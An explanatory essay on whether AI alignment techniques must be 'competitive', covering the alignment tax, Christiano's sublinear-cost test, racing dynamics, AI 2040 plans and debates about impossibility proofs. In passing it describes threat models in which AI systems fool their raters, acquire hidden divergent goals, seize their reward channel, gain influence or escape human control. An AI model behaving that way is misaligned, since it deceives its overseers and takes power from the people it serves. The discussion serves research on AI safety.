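# Competitiveness as a requirement on alignment solutions

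## What it means for an alignment technique to be competitive

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an artificial intelligence system try to do what its developers or users intend. This definition follows Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In an interview with Filan (2021), he described alignment as the system trying to do what you want it to do. In this sense, an aligned system can still fail because it misreads an instruction or lacks the skill for the job. An unaligned system works towards a different goal, however skilled it is.

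Alignment techniques usually have drawbacks for the developers who use them. A developer may have to hire people to judge a model's answers, buy more computing power, wait some months longer, or accept a system that is worse at certain tasks. Some alignment researchers call a technique competitive when its drawbacks are small enough that developers who use it do not fall behind those who do not. They hold that the drawbacks must be very small, because competing developers will otherwise abandon the technique. Other researchers think this requirement is too strict.

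### The unaligned baseline

An alignment technique's competitiveness is usually judged by comparing the aligned system with the unaligned baseline, the system the same developer could have built without the technique.

Christiano observes that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system, because a developer can build a spreadsheet instead. A spreadsheet will not deceive its owner or resist being switched off, but it will not design a drug or run a warehouse either. The question is therefore how much a developer has to give up for safety, and answering it for a given proposal requires knowing what the resulting system can do and what the same money would otherwise have bought.

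The baseline is hard to measure against because it is a system that the developer could have built but usually did not. Christiano would pick a particular design and treat it as the benchmark that an aligned system has to match. One of his benchmarks has three parts, which are trained in parallel. The first chooses actions by searching ahead through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does. The second predicts what the system will observe after each action. The third learns to score such sequences by imitating people's scores. He thought that such a system could plausibly outcompete humans if its networks were very large.

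Christiano also thought this benchmark unsafe, for two reasons. First, it searches for sequences that look good to the people scoring them, and it may be easier to make the cameras show a good world than to make the world good. Second, many different networks would earn high scores during training, and some would have picked up goals that differ from the intended one but lead to different behaviour only in new situations. The benchmark already includes a good deal of human judgement. An unaligned baseline can be the natural product of ordinary methods, without anyone having been careless. Christiano aimed for a variant that would be nearly as good and would do nothing terrible.

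Whether an alignment technique is competitive depends on how much it sets a developer back, compared with the system the developer would have built without it, and on where the other developers stand. Suppose a technique delays a system by six months. A company a year ahead of its nearest rival can use the technique and still be first, but a company one month ahead can't. Strictly speaking, then, we can't call a technique competitive without assuming something about the rivals.

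### The alignment tax

Researchers call what developers give up by aligning a system, compared with the unaligned baseline, the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. As AISafety.info's introductory article *what is an alignment tax* explains, this includes money, extra working time for developers, extra computing power and lost performance.

Suppose a company makes its model safer by having it write two answers to every question and using a checking program to pick the safer one. Leaving aside the checker, the company now needs twice as much inference compute, the computing power used each time a finished model answers, so this part of the tax is 100%. If the model instead writes three answers to the riskiest fifth of questions and one answer to the rest, the average question takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times the original compute, and the tax is 40%. These percentages leave out the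 months engineers spent on the checker and any good answers it threw away. There is no agreed rate for converting months or lost ability into compute, which is one reason to keep training cost, performance and timing as separate tests.

The alignment tax can range from zero to so high that alignment is practically impossible. If the tax is zero, the developer loses nothing by aligning the system and so has no reason to release an unaligned one. At the other extreme, the aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power, or be useless once built, as a spreadsheet would be for designing drugs. The developer then has to choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. AISafety.info expects the actual tax to fall somewhere in between, which seems likely. A tax of exactly zero is hard to imagine for any technique that makes a system wait for a person's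 approval, because the person is slower than the system and has to be paid.

The alignment tax can change as systems become more capable. A technique might impose a 5% tax at one level of ability and stop working altogether for more capable systems. Beyond that point, an unaligned system could form and carry out plans that no aligned system could match with any amount of extra time or money. A reported tax of 5% is therefore established only for the systems tested so far.

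According to *alignment tax*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* distinguished two approaches to the tax. The first is to find ways of paying it, either by persuading a single company to accept it or by helping a group of companies or governments accept it together, so that none falls behind the others. The second is to reduce it. Researchers can speed up work on the kinds of AI that are already easy to align, in the hope that developers will come to prefer them, or they can look for low-tax ways to align the kinds that developers already use.

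Suppose an alignment technique makes a model 30% more expensive to run. Someone who works on paying this tax tries to convince a company's directors that the extra cost is worth it, or drafts a rule that would impose the same cost on all the company's competitors. Someone who works on reducing the tax tries to bring the 30% down to 3%. The requirement that alignment techniques be competitive applies to this second kind of work, but the two are connected, because a small tax takes less persuasion and rule-making than a large one.

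### The post of February 2017 and its test

Christiano set out the requirement in a post of 6 February 2017, writing that he was most interested in alignment methods that are secure, competitive and scalable.

He used "secure" to mean that a method should hold up even in the least convenient circumstances, as if an adversary had chosen them, and that researchers should have an argument for this, not just successful trials. He used "scalable" to mean that a method should work just as well when the underlying learning system becomes much more powerful. A handwritten reward function, which is a formula that scores the system's performance, probably isn't scalable, because a clever enough system will find the places where the formula differs from what its writer wanted. A method that breaks down with each new generation of systems also needs repeated repairs, and each time the developer must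 choose between paying for them and pushing ahead.

His ideal of competitiveness was an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. Developers should not have to do special engineering for each field in which they use the system, and the system should not need much more data or computation. The alignment technique also should not force developers to use particular methods or keep them from using others. For example, a technique that works only for an older kind of model may add nothing to the cost of that model and still be uncompetitive, because everybody else has moved on to a better kind.

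The ideal is a tax of zero, but he then gave a weaker and more precise test. He would count an alignment strategy as a success if the additional resources it needs grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the system as a whole. As AI systems become more powerful, the share of resources that goes to alignment research and extra computation at run time should fall toward zero. If *B* is the total budget for a generation of systems and *A*(*B*) is the part that alignment takes up, the strategy passes if *A*(*B*)/*B* tends to 0 as *B* grows.

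The following numbers are invented. Each generation has ten times the budget of the last, and the unit might be a million dollars. For the technique whose alignment cost is a shrinking share of the budget, that cost is twice the square root of the budget.

| Generation | Total budget | Cost of alignment, shrinking share | Cost of alignment, constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
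| 2 | 1,000 | 63 (6.3%) | 200 (20%) |
| 3 | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |

The two techniques cost the same in the first generation. By the third, a developer who uses the technique with the constant share has 8,000 left for everything else, and one who uses the technique with the shrinking share has 9,800, while a rival who skips alignment has the full 10,000. With the shrinking share, alignment spending has still risen tenfold, from 20 to 200. The test permits this because it concerns only the proportion of the budget spent on alignment.

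The test does not fully match the definition of "competitive". A technique that always takes 1% of the budget fails because its share never shrinks, but few developers would fall behind by using it. Conversely, a technique that takes 90% of the budget in the first generation, 60% in the second and 30% in the third may be on its way to passing, but no developer under competitive pressure would use it in the meantime. The test tracks the long-run trend in a technique's share of the budget as systems get stronger. That makes sense if the strongest systems are the most dangerous, but it reveals little about whether a given company could adopt a given technique next year without falling behind.

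Christiano's baseline for competitiveness is the system that a given research programme would otherwise have produced. In a discussion with a critic, he said he wanted a general recipe that could take any programme that might lead to powerful AI, with its hardware, type of model and training algorithms, and produce an aligned system that can compete with that baseline. He had at first asked that the recipe need only a fixed amount of extra work, however large the programme. He withdrew this as too strong and asked instead that the extra work be sublinear, growing more slowly than the programme.

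The critic replied that a recipe for each programme might not be enough. Even if two programmes each had a good recipe, someone could combine their products into an unaligned system that was more efficient than either and had no recipe. The right baseline would then be the output of the whole world's research taken together. Christiano hoped to solve the first programme, then the second, then the combination, and to choose the order by guessing which combinations developers would really use. He expected that in many cases a researcher who could handle the two separately could handle them together, but he granted that some combinations would bring new problems. I think this concedes a fair part of the objection. The baseline changes as the field develops, so a technique that is competitive with today's methods has to be reassessed when those methods change.

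### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that alignment techniques should be competitive can mean at least three things. It can mean that competitiveness is desirable, so that if two techniques work equally well, the one with less overhead is better. It can mean that competitiveness should guide research, so that researchers look first for techniques that might add almost no overhead and treat high overhead as a problem to work on. Or it can mean that only competitive techniques are worth developing.

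If competitiveness is merely desirable, the technique that takes a constant 20% of the budget is a good one with a drawback. If competitiveness should guide research, researchers should spend their time reducing the 20% or finding a different approach, though they may keep the technique in reserve. On the strongest reading, they should drop it. Hardly anyone would dispute that using less of the budget is better, but people disagree about the other two readings.

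Christiano's text supports the claims that competitiveness is desirable and that it should guide research. He thought that his three conditions should direct work on alignment, that they narrow the field a great deal, and that most research programmes are very unlikely to meet them. He also expected society to be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency to align AI reliably, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim, though a reader could infer that claim from the rest of the post. If society will accept some loss, then a technique that causes a modest, lasting one has some value. Christiano wanted researchers to make it as easy as they could for everyone to agree to the loss, and he thought a larger loss would make agreement harder. He also allowed that the conditions might be impossible to meet, in which case he thought understanding the obstacles could guide less ambitious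 work.

Whichever reading one adopts, there is still the question of how low the tax has to be. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two standards. Fully competitive safety would let a careful developer keep pace with even extremely incautious ones, all the way up to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, and it requires a tax close to zero. Adequately competitive safety requires only a tax low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent a disaster in which AI systems escape human control. Carlsmith thinks the adequate standard is enough.

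Christiano's shrinking-share standard is much closer to the full standard than to the adequate one. Whether a technique meets the adequate standard depends on circumstances outside the laboratory. A technique with a 20% overhead could fail it in a close race between ten companies. The same technique could meet it a year later if a new law required all ten to accept that overhead.

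## The argument that costly techniques will be abandoned, and its critics

Christiano's requirement rests on a prediction about what developers do when safety is expensive. In his post of February 2017 he wrote that developers "can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques", because whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems. He made the point in three short paragraphs. Written out for a technique with a substantial alignment tax, it contains these premises:

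1. Developers who use the technique get a system that costs more than the unaligned baseline, or does less.
2. At least one capable developer will skip the technique to avoid that cost.
3. Customers, money or military power will go to the more efficient system.
4. The most efficient systems will therefore have the most influence on the long-run future.
5. Only an agreement that binds every serious developer could prevent this, and the higher the cost, the harder it is to reach one.

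It follows that, without such an agreement, unaligned systems will end up with most of the influence. Critics therefore have to dispute a premise or find a situation the argument doesn't cover.

### How plausible the premises are

A technique with a substantial tax costs more by definition, so the first premise is in doubt only if developers could find one with a low tax instead. In an interview, Christiano gave an example of why finding one is difficult. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The AI's owners can either approve a design they don't understand or refuse it. If they always refuse such proposals, they lose everything the AI could have done for reasons they can't understand.

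Wei Dai, who raised the problem of combined research programmes, also doubted that AI could be aligned to complicated human values without overhead. A system that has to consult a person, or work out what people value, is more complex than one with a simple goal, and its developers have to design, maintain and secure the extra parts. Christiano replied that he hoped the overhead would be sublinear and did not expect it to be zero.

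The premise that some developer will skip a costly technique is not obvious, because a developer who loses control of its own system suffers too. To skip the technique, a developer has to doubt the danger or think that a rival will take the same risk anyway. In a discussion in December 2022, Christiano himself predicted that AI companies would put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked. He expected concern about safety to delay development by three to six months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median case among those that look bad. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture expected only 1–5% of investment. AI companies have held back some models for safety reasons. The premise is more plausible as a claim that the least careful developer will accept only so much expense or delay, and will not use a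 technique that requires more.

*Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, presents a more recent version of the worry. According to the essay, the advantage of moving first could keep developers from properly using even a working solution, and those who slow down risk losing ground to less careful ones. This goes beyond Christiano's premise, since a developer in a hurry may misapply a technique that adds little work as well as skip one that adds a lot.

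Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defended the premise about customers in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies have equally capable models and one company's safety measures make its model worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch. Leike thought that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive in such a market, particularly for models accessed through a programming interface, because customers can easily change supplier. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people went on to use the competitors. He added that the products differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the safeguards were responsible.

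Customers also want some of what alignment provides. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred models trained to follow instructions over models of similar size without that training. Competition therefore mainly discourages the parts of alignment that customers don't notice, such as precautions against a system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

The premise about influence on the future depends on what kind of disadvantage alignment imposes. Suppose people and their aligned systems begin with 99% of the world's resources and unaligned systems with 1%. Christiano has argued that if the two kinds of system are equally efficient, people can expect to keep about 99%, because they can copy whatever strategy the unaligned systems use to gain influence. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption.

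A large one-time cost of alignment can matter less than a small cost that compounds by slowing growth. In an invented example, if the aligned side starts with 99% of all resources and loses a tenth of them once, it still holds 98.9% of what remains. If instead its resources double every twelve months and the unaligned side's every ten, the unaligned side catches up after about 33 years. If the aligned side's resources double only every twenty months, that takes about 11 years.

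Christiano thought that controls on AI would be hard to enforce within one country and harder to enforce between countries. A country that handicapped its own AI industry out of caution "would face the risk of being overtaken by a less prudent competitor". A higher cost probably makes agreement harder. A company that secretly ignores a rule costing 2% of its budget gains little, while one that ignores a rule costing 50% doubles what it can spend on everything else, so inspectors have to be much better at catching it. Agreement also depends on how strong the evidence of danger is. In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that the clearer and stronger the case that a system is dangerous, the more people can do about it. Governments that are convinced of a danger may accept a cost that they would otherwise reject.

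### Why the strongest claim does not follow

The five premises, if true, show that a costly technique won't be enough if nobody compels unwilling developers to use it. The stronger claim that only competitive techniques are worth developing requires the further premise that a costly technique does no good unless everyone uses it.

Whether that is true depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If one unaligned system anywhere is enough to destroy everything, a technique that nine out of ten developers adopt is close to worthless. If influence instead follows resources, as in Christiano's example of the 99% and the 1%, every developer who adopts the technique increases the share of the future that aligned systems control. Adoption by nine out of ten then provides most of the benefit, at least as long as the technique's competitive disadvantage doesn't compound. The strongest claim requires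 the first scenario, while Christiano's strategy-stealing argument applies to the second.

A costly technique can also make an agreement possible. A government can't require companies to use a technique that nobody has invented. Once a technique exists and its cost is known, negotiators can make a definite proposal, even if the cost is higher than anyone would like.

In some situations, a developer can also use a costly technique without falling behind in any way that matters. It may be far enough ahead to lose some of its lead, a law may impose the same burden on its rivals, the burden may shrink after the first version, or the system may have no competitors for the work it does.

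### Spending a lead

The most detailed recent plan for spending a lead is in *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the project's plans. Plan A is a deal between the US and China, Plan B is sabotage of China, Plan C is to spend some of the lead on safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is to halt indefinitely. The plans differ mainly in how much governments and companies are willing to give up.

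Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project described Plan C in a technical supplement, which they call a very rough draft. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that they assume a responsible company is between one and twelve months ahead of its rivals and will slow down for several months if it must. By default, the company keeps making its AI more capable until the AI could take over both AI research and safety research if it were trustworthy. The company then pauses, spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy, and hands the research over to it.

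Greenblatt and Larsen want the pause to come late because a more capable AI gets more safety research done in each month of delay. They would also keep some of the lead in reserve, since the AI will need time to make its own successors safe.

A company can absorb a single delay shorter than its lead, but a delay that recurs with every new generation of AI can use up the lead. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its rivals. A technique that delays it once by six months leaves it three months ahead. If a technique instead adds two months to every generation, the company is one month ahead after four generations and behind after the fifth. Its rivals may also speed up, perhaps by stealing its work.

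Greenblatt and Larsen think that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. They argue that if alignment still puts developers at a competitive disadvantage after the handover, the leader can't solve the problem by sharing its technique, because rivals who are racing hard will choose not to use it. The leader could even lose to them if it keeps giving up too much competitiveness for safety. If the technique has little effect on competitiveness, the leader can share it, and many companies can end up with aligned AI.

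Defenders of Christiano's requirement can accept nearly all of this. On Greenblatt and Larsen's account, the lead provides a few months to find a competitive technique or a way to restrain rivals. But under this plan, if an uncompetitive technique keeps an AI that does research trustworthy for six months, and that AI finds a competitive technique, then the uncompetitive one was worth developing even though no rival ever used it.

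A leader could also stop and let its rivals pass. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, lists choosing to be overtaken among the possible outcomes. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that such a company could put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever is ahead, and that its sacrifice would show governments it took the danger seriously. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to this. Letting rivals pass also makes it more important that safety techniques be competitive, since the company now ahead has to want to use them.

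### Binding every developer

Christiano allowed for binding agreements from the start, and his fifth premise is only that they are hard to reach. Plan A in *AI 2040* is a scenario meant to show how one could come about. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, from 2030 to 2040. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox describe a deal that lets each side verify the other's compliance and bans runaway self-improvement by AI. The two countries then spend a decade working cautiously to solve alignment.

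Both countries in this scenario make a very large sacrifice by giving up ten years of superintelligence. If larger sacrifices always made an agreement less likely, Plan A would be the least realistic plan of all. Plan A treats the agreement as plausible enough to aim for, and presumably assumes that the governments will be frightened enough to accept the delay. But it recommends the deal rather than forecasting it, so the scenario isn't evidence that governments would agree.

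Defenders of the requirement can point out that competitive techniques would help here as well. During the decade of delay, each government would be watching for the other to stop complying. The less each gives up by complying, the longer the deal is likely to last. If researchers found an alignment technique with almost no tax, the two countries could end the delay without returning to the race. But researchers who think such a deal is likely have less reason to reject a technique with a 30% tax, because a treaty could require everyone to use it.

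### Costs that fall, and work without a rival

First versions of a technique often take a lot of work because engineers have to build everything from scratch. Leike reported that aligning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about nine months, including collecting people's judgements of the model's answers and training on them. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code. Rejecting the technique because it first took nine months would have been a mistake.

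But Leike warned against extending this trend. More capable models will eventually need different techniques, particularly for work that people find hard to check, and the time saved on the old techniques won't help with the new ones. Developers become more efficient at a process by repeating it, and the dangerous generation of systems may need a process nobody has used before. The developer also has to stay in business while a technique is still expensive. Reducing a technique's overhead to 5% over three years doesn't help a company that loses its customers in the first year.

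Leike's main argument against a strict requirement is that AI systems that do alignment research could bear a tax of ten or even a hundred times, because they don't have to compete in a market. A company that sells a chatbot has to worry about a rival's chatbot that is 10% cheaper, but a company that uses AI to study alignment can share its results with everybody and won't lose customers if the work is inefficient.

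He considered two cases. In one, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of the price of developing the new system without the tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%. In the other, researchers need to find a single solution that works for all later systems, so all that matters is whether people can raise enough money before it is too late. Suppose the search would cost $1 billion without the tax, and governments and companies can raise $50 billion. They could afford the search if the tax raised its cost to $10 billion, but not if it raised it to $100 billion.

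The larger figure fits the first case badly. If the research costs a hundred times as much, it rises from 1% of the cost of developing the new system to 100%. A developer could afford that increase only if the research started at a much smaller share, such as 0.01%, which would rise to 1%.

Leike added two conditions. Alignment research has to keep up with the growth of AI capabilities, because otherwise developers will have to slow down or pause, which he thought would be very difficult to coordinate. The alignment tax also must not keep rising from one generation of models to the next. If each generation were 20% more expensive to align than the one before, the cost would be about two and a half times its starting level after five increases.

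Christiano's side can reply that AI systems that do alignment research compete for computing power even if they have no customers. A company that gives a tenth of its computers to slow, carefully supervised alignment research has fewer left for making its next model, while a careless rival can use all of its computers for that. And if the research produces a technique that makes products 30% more expensive, the original argument applies to those products. So Leike's argument gives good grounds for accepting a costly technique inside the laboratory, as long as the research systems are ready in time, but products sold outside it still need a cheap one.

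### Researchers who wanted to do one thing, or to win

In the interview with AI Impacts, Christiano said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, was more willing than he was to settle for an AI that does one thing. His interviewer had mentioned an AI that people could ask to copy a strawberry without causing much damage elsewhere, and Christiano said it was odd even to define competitiveness for such a system. He guessed that MIRI's researchers would settle for less partly because they were more pessimistic about solving alignment.

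Dai wrote that Christiano wanted aligned systems to match unaligned systems built with the same mainstream methods, while MIRI wanted to beat unaligned systems to prevent them from improving themselves explosively. He added that some people at MIRI may have chosen this goal because they feared what would happen if they only matched unaligned systems, not because they expected winning to be easy.

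Both accounts are second-hand, but they are compatible if the AI's only task is to stop the race. Another participant in Dai's discussion described such a strategy, which is to build the least powerful AI that can stabilise the world situation and then take plenty of time to decide what to do with the future. Such a system needs to be ready before its rivals and good enough at one decisive task, but it doesn't need to write software or run factories as cheaply as they do.

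This makes the requirement easier to meet in one way, because a narrow system can be useless for most commercial purposes. It is harder to meet in another, because if the system has to be finished first, its developers can't use a technique that adds a year. They also have to compete with the budgets of the whole AI industry, whereas Christiano hoped to align whatever methods the industry was already using. Somebody then has to specify the decisive task. Greenblatt and Larsen's list of ways a leader might stop its competitors includes hacking them and taking over the world by persuasion or with a private military. A competitive technique that rivals adopted voluntarily would be much safer than any of these, if researchers could find one.

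### Leaving competition out of the definition

Carlsmith defines the alignment problem more narrowly, so that solving it doesn't require fully competitive safety. On his definition, people have solved the problem if they have avoided losing control of AI, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and built superintelligent agents whose main useful abilities they can safely draw on.

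Carlsmith thinks competition matters, but that people who have solved the narrower problem will have excellent help with the rest. A safe superintelligence could design its successors, improve cooperation between governments, and deal with dangers created by careless developers. If it can't find a safe way to build something more powerful, people working today wouldn't have found one either. Carlsmith also observes that almost everyone has a reason to avoid losing control. A careless developer may become careful when it learns more about the danger or gets a technique that makes caution easier.

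Carlsmith admits that a solution in his sense isn't enough to make people safe when competition continues, because other conditions also have to hold. The developer with the solution may control too small a share of the world's power, or its technique may be too slow to keep up with competitors. Someone else's AI may already have escaped. He leaves these possibilities out of his definition to concentrate on the technical problem.

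Defenders of Christiano's argument can reply that those other conditions are hard to meet in a close race, and that a competitive technique would satisfy several of them at once. Carlsmith's answer would depend on how much time the first safe superintelligence has to help. If it has a year before a careless rival catches up, it may find a competitive technique itself or help governments negotiate an agreement. If the rival is only three weeks behind, the developers of the safe system probably need to have a competitive technique already.

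## Whether researchers should hold out for a solution that costs almost nothing

Christiano had another reason for the requirement besides the race between developers. He thought researchers could easily tell whether their techniques were plausibly competitive, but would find it very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive one would fall short.

If a technique forbade developers to train AI on tasks lasting more than a day, it clearly wouldn't be competitive in general, because some developer would want to train on longer tasks. But to estimate its alignment tax, a researcher would have to know how much that training will matter for systems nobody has built. A researcher who likes the technique can easily decide that it won't matter much. Christiano thought such guesses tend to be too optimistic, and that a higher standard makes it easier to stay honest. He also thought that a technique that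 works with every kind of AI researchers can foresee is more likely to work with kinds they can't.

This is a good argument against wishful thinking, but a researcher who drops every technique with an uncertain tax will also drop some whose tax would have turned out to be small, such as 2%. The argument is also weaker for a technique that developers can already try on a working system, because they can measure at least part of the tax there. It applies best to early theoretical work, which is what Christiano was doing.

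### Looking for the exact reason for failure

A strict standard may be impossible to meet, and Christiano's approach includes a plan for that. The researcher Jessica Taylor, who set out the thinking behind it, starts from the idea that almost every technical problem is either solvable or unsolvable for a good reason. Her example is a model that learns to predict one quantity from another. Statisticians can guarantee roughly how well the model will do on new cases if those cases come from the same source as the training examples. They can't if the new cases are recognisably different, because models that agree on all the examples may disagree completely about the new cases. A statistician who understands this stops looking for the guarantee and collects better examples.

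On this view, alignment researchers should alternate between proposing solutions and looking for reasons why whole classes of solutions must fail. They should start with the full problem, which is to match unaligned systems by using the same methods, and give it up only when they find what Taylor calls a fundamental obstruction. They could then use the obstruction to choose a weaker goal and to help persuade others that developers have to coordinate because aligned AI can't prevail by competing.

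Taylor thought the full problem was a natural place to start because safety researchers are a small part of the AI field and probably won't invent better AI than everyone else. They therefore need a way to align whatever kind of AI works. If an unaligned system is competent because training adjusts it step by step towards higher scores, they should look for an aligned system that is competent for the same reason.

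Christiano gave the word "obstruction" an exact meaning for one part of his research, capability amplification. Amplification means producing a better policy from an existing one, perhaps using far more time and computing power, where a policy is a rule by which a system chooses what to do. According to the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, a policy is reachable from a weaker one if a chain of amplifications leads from the weaker policy to one at least as good as the stronger. An obstruction is a way of dividing all policies into a low group and a high group so that no policy in the low group can be amplified into one as good as any policy in the high group.

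Suppose researchers can amplify a weak system by having many copies of it divide up a problem. The copies might manage any calculation this way but never learn a foreign language, because no copy can handle a long enough piece of the language. Policies that don't know the language would be in the low group, and the researchers would know which ability their method can't supply. They could look for another way to teach languages, or tell governments that systems aligned by this method will be poor translators.

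Christiano considered a possible obstruction in which an AI builds a model of how people judge translations, then searches for the translation that the model scores highest. He thought algorithms of this kind might be impossible to align without losing their efficiency, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

### A version small enough to analyse

Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019) replaces machine learning with a much simpler imaginary tool called Opt. Opt takes a program that scores strings of *n* binary digits and finds the string with the highest score, using only as much computation as scoring *n* strings. Without Opt, a developer would have to score all 2ⁿ strings. For strings of 40 digits, that is about 1.1 trillion evaluations instead of 40.

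A developer can build a powerful unaligned AI by using Opt twice. The first use finds a program that predicts well the data the developer has collected from many sensors, including a channel that delivers rewards. The second finds a policy that earns high rewards when it interacts with that program. Such a policy may gain influence over the world to secure its rewards, and may seize the reward channel itself. Christiano wanted an aligned AI that could gain influence just as effectively but would use it to give people security and time to reflect, and would keep following their instructions.

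Ideally, he wanted the extra cost, as a proportion of the total, to approach zero as models became more complex, and at worst to be a constant factor. This is looser than his February 2017 test, which a technique with a constant proportional cost fails.

Christiano's main proposal at the time, iterated amplification, doesn't fit the toy model well because it has to use Opt many times to train a series of systems, each with help from copies of the one before. He thought this might be acceptable if every system were twice as long as its predecessor. The lengths *n* + *n*/2 + *n*/4 + … add up to less than 2*n*, so the whole series would need at most about twice the resources of the last system. But he expected a solution would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

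Opt can also look for situations in which a given policy behaves badly, provided there is a program that recognises bad behaviour. In the comments on the post, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that Opt can check a finished policy for its worst case but can't search directly for a policy whose worst case is good, because that would mean using Opt inside the program that Opt is searching. Developers could refuse to run any policy that fails the check, so the worst outcome would be a system that does nothing. The tax would be small if a policy passed, but total if none did. A third participant doubted that anyone could write the program that recognises bad behaviour, and Christiano replied only that he hoped someone could.

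Christiano thought the toy problem would be worth studying even if it proved impossible to solve. Researchers would get practice with impossibility arguments, find out whether such arguments could convince a sceptic, and learn what a solution to harder cases must look like. He thought an impossibility result would be only slightly bad news for real machine learning, which improves a system in many small steps and might be easier to align.

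### Whether anyone could show that it is impossible

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that Christiano's conditions were necessary for a good outcome. He mainly worried that even if they are impossible to meet, researchers may never find that out. They could spend several years trying to build a system that they know will never fail catastrophically. It could be that nobody can know this about any system, even though the systems they would have built anyway would never fail that way. The researchers would then find neither a solution nor an obstruction, and most of their work would be wasted.

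Shah's example is about security, but the same thing could happen with competitiveness. Researchers could spend ten years looking for a technique with almost no tax, without finding one or ruling one out, while nobody develops a technique with an 8% tax that every company would have accepted.

Shah said his view came from pessimism about conceptual thinking, which seemed to him the main way to find a fundamental obstruction. Putting it this way made him less confident in the view, because he could think of a few cases where conceptual thinking had been very important.

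Wei Dai made a similar point about the toy problem, using cryptography as an example. A researcher who finds a flaw in a cipher can show it to everybody. Cryptographers usually can't prove that a cipher has no flaws, so they rely on many clever people having tried and failed to break it. Showing that every cipher above a certain speed must be insecure is harder still, and Dai said that nobody knew how to prove anything like this. He thought an argument that no aligned AI can match the unaligned one would be of this hardest kind. Aligned AI could be impossible even if no short argument would convince people of it.

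Christiano replied that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument for why, though he admitted that researchers might not find one. He also suggested the easier question of whether there is any hope of an AI that people can know to be aligned. This reduces the difficulty, because a system that is safe for reasons nobody could recognise no longer counts as a solution. But Christiano offered no rule for when to stop looking. A research group could set itself a limit, such as moving to a less demanding goal after two years without progress. That would meet much of Shah's objection, but it would abandon the principle that only an obstruction justifies weakening the goal.

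### Many small costs

Dai expected alignment to add overhead, but he doubted that the overhead would have a single cause. He thought that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all the possible designs, so probably nothing fundamental prevents people from building one. In his view, an aligned AI would take more time and money than an unaligned one for many "messy" reasons. Researchers might prove that certain approaches fail, but those approaches would cover only a tiny part of the possible designs.

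If forty separate precautions each make a system 1% more expensive, the system ends up about 49% more expensive. No single precaution is a barrier, and there may be nothing to prove about the combination. An engineer could keep making each precaution slightly less expensive indefinitely without learning whether the total will ever be acceptable.

Christiano answered that he expected to find either a general recipe for aligning whatever a research programme produces or a kind of AI for which he could show that no recipe works. He wasn't asking whether an efficient aligned AI exists. Dai replied that a single hard-to-align design wouldn't persuade people to coordinate, because they would assume that someone could build a competitive aligned AI in another way. Christiano thought it was enough to show that one research programme was dangerous. The people running it might switch to a safer one,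 or continue and agree that other measures were needed.

His reply answers the objection about persuasion better than the one about small costs. A proof about one widely used method would give regulators something definite to act on, even if other methods remained open. But if the difficulty consists of many small costs, there may be no such proof for any method. The sublinear test helps somewhat, because a one-time engineering cost, such as designing a secure way for the system to consult people, takes a shrinking share of a growing budget however messy the work is. The danger comes from costs that grow in proportion to the budget, such as a person's time for every important decision.

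The two sides were closer in their practical conclusions than in their arguments. Dai said he wasn't arguing against Christiano's research, only for pursuing other ways of reducing the risk at the same time. Taylor remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. But she thought that if it failed, it would probably be because finding one good AI is far easier than converting every unaligned one, so she also favored pursuing other approaches in parallel. Christiano thought improving institutions might be the most useful work, even for someone who cared only about the risk from AI.

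### Solving the expensive version first

Dai proposed that researchers first try to build an uncompetitive aligned AI, one that might need much more training data or use Opt many more times than the unaligned system. If they can't build even that, a competitive version is probably impossible or beyond their abilities. They might also produce a design but be unable to tell whether it is aligned, which Dai thought would be very useful to learn, even from an uncompetitive design.

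Christiano asked what would count as a solution if competitiveness weren't required, such as whether an AI that imitates a human and runs very fast would be acceptable. He thought the details were worth working out but not a top priority, since he didn't expect the difficulties to be very similar to those of the strict problem. He used the strict requirement to narrow the search and make an impossibility argument easier to construct. He was willing to allow a polynomial slowdown, in which running time grows as some fixed power of the original running time, but he didn't want to drop the requirement altogether.

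A polynomial slowdown can still be enormous. If an unaligned system takes 1,000 units of computation and the aligned one takes the square of that, the aligned one needs a thousand times as much, and no company could sell it in competition with the unaligned one. Christiano was therefore prepared to study techniques too slow to compete commercially, as long as the limit on their computation ruled out brute force.

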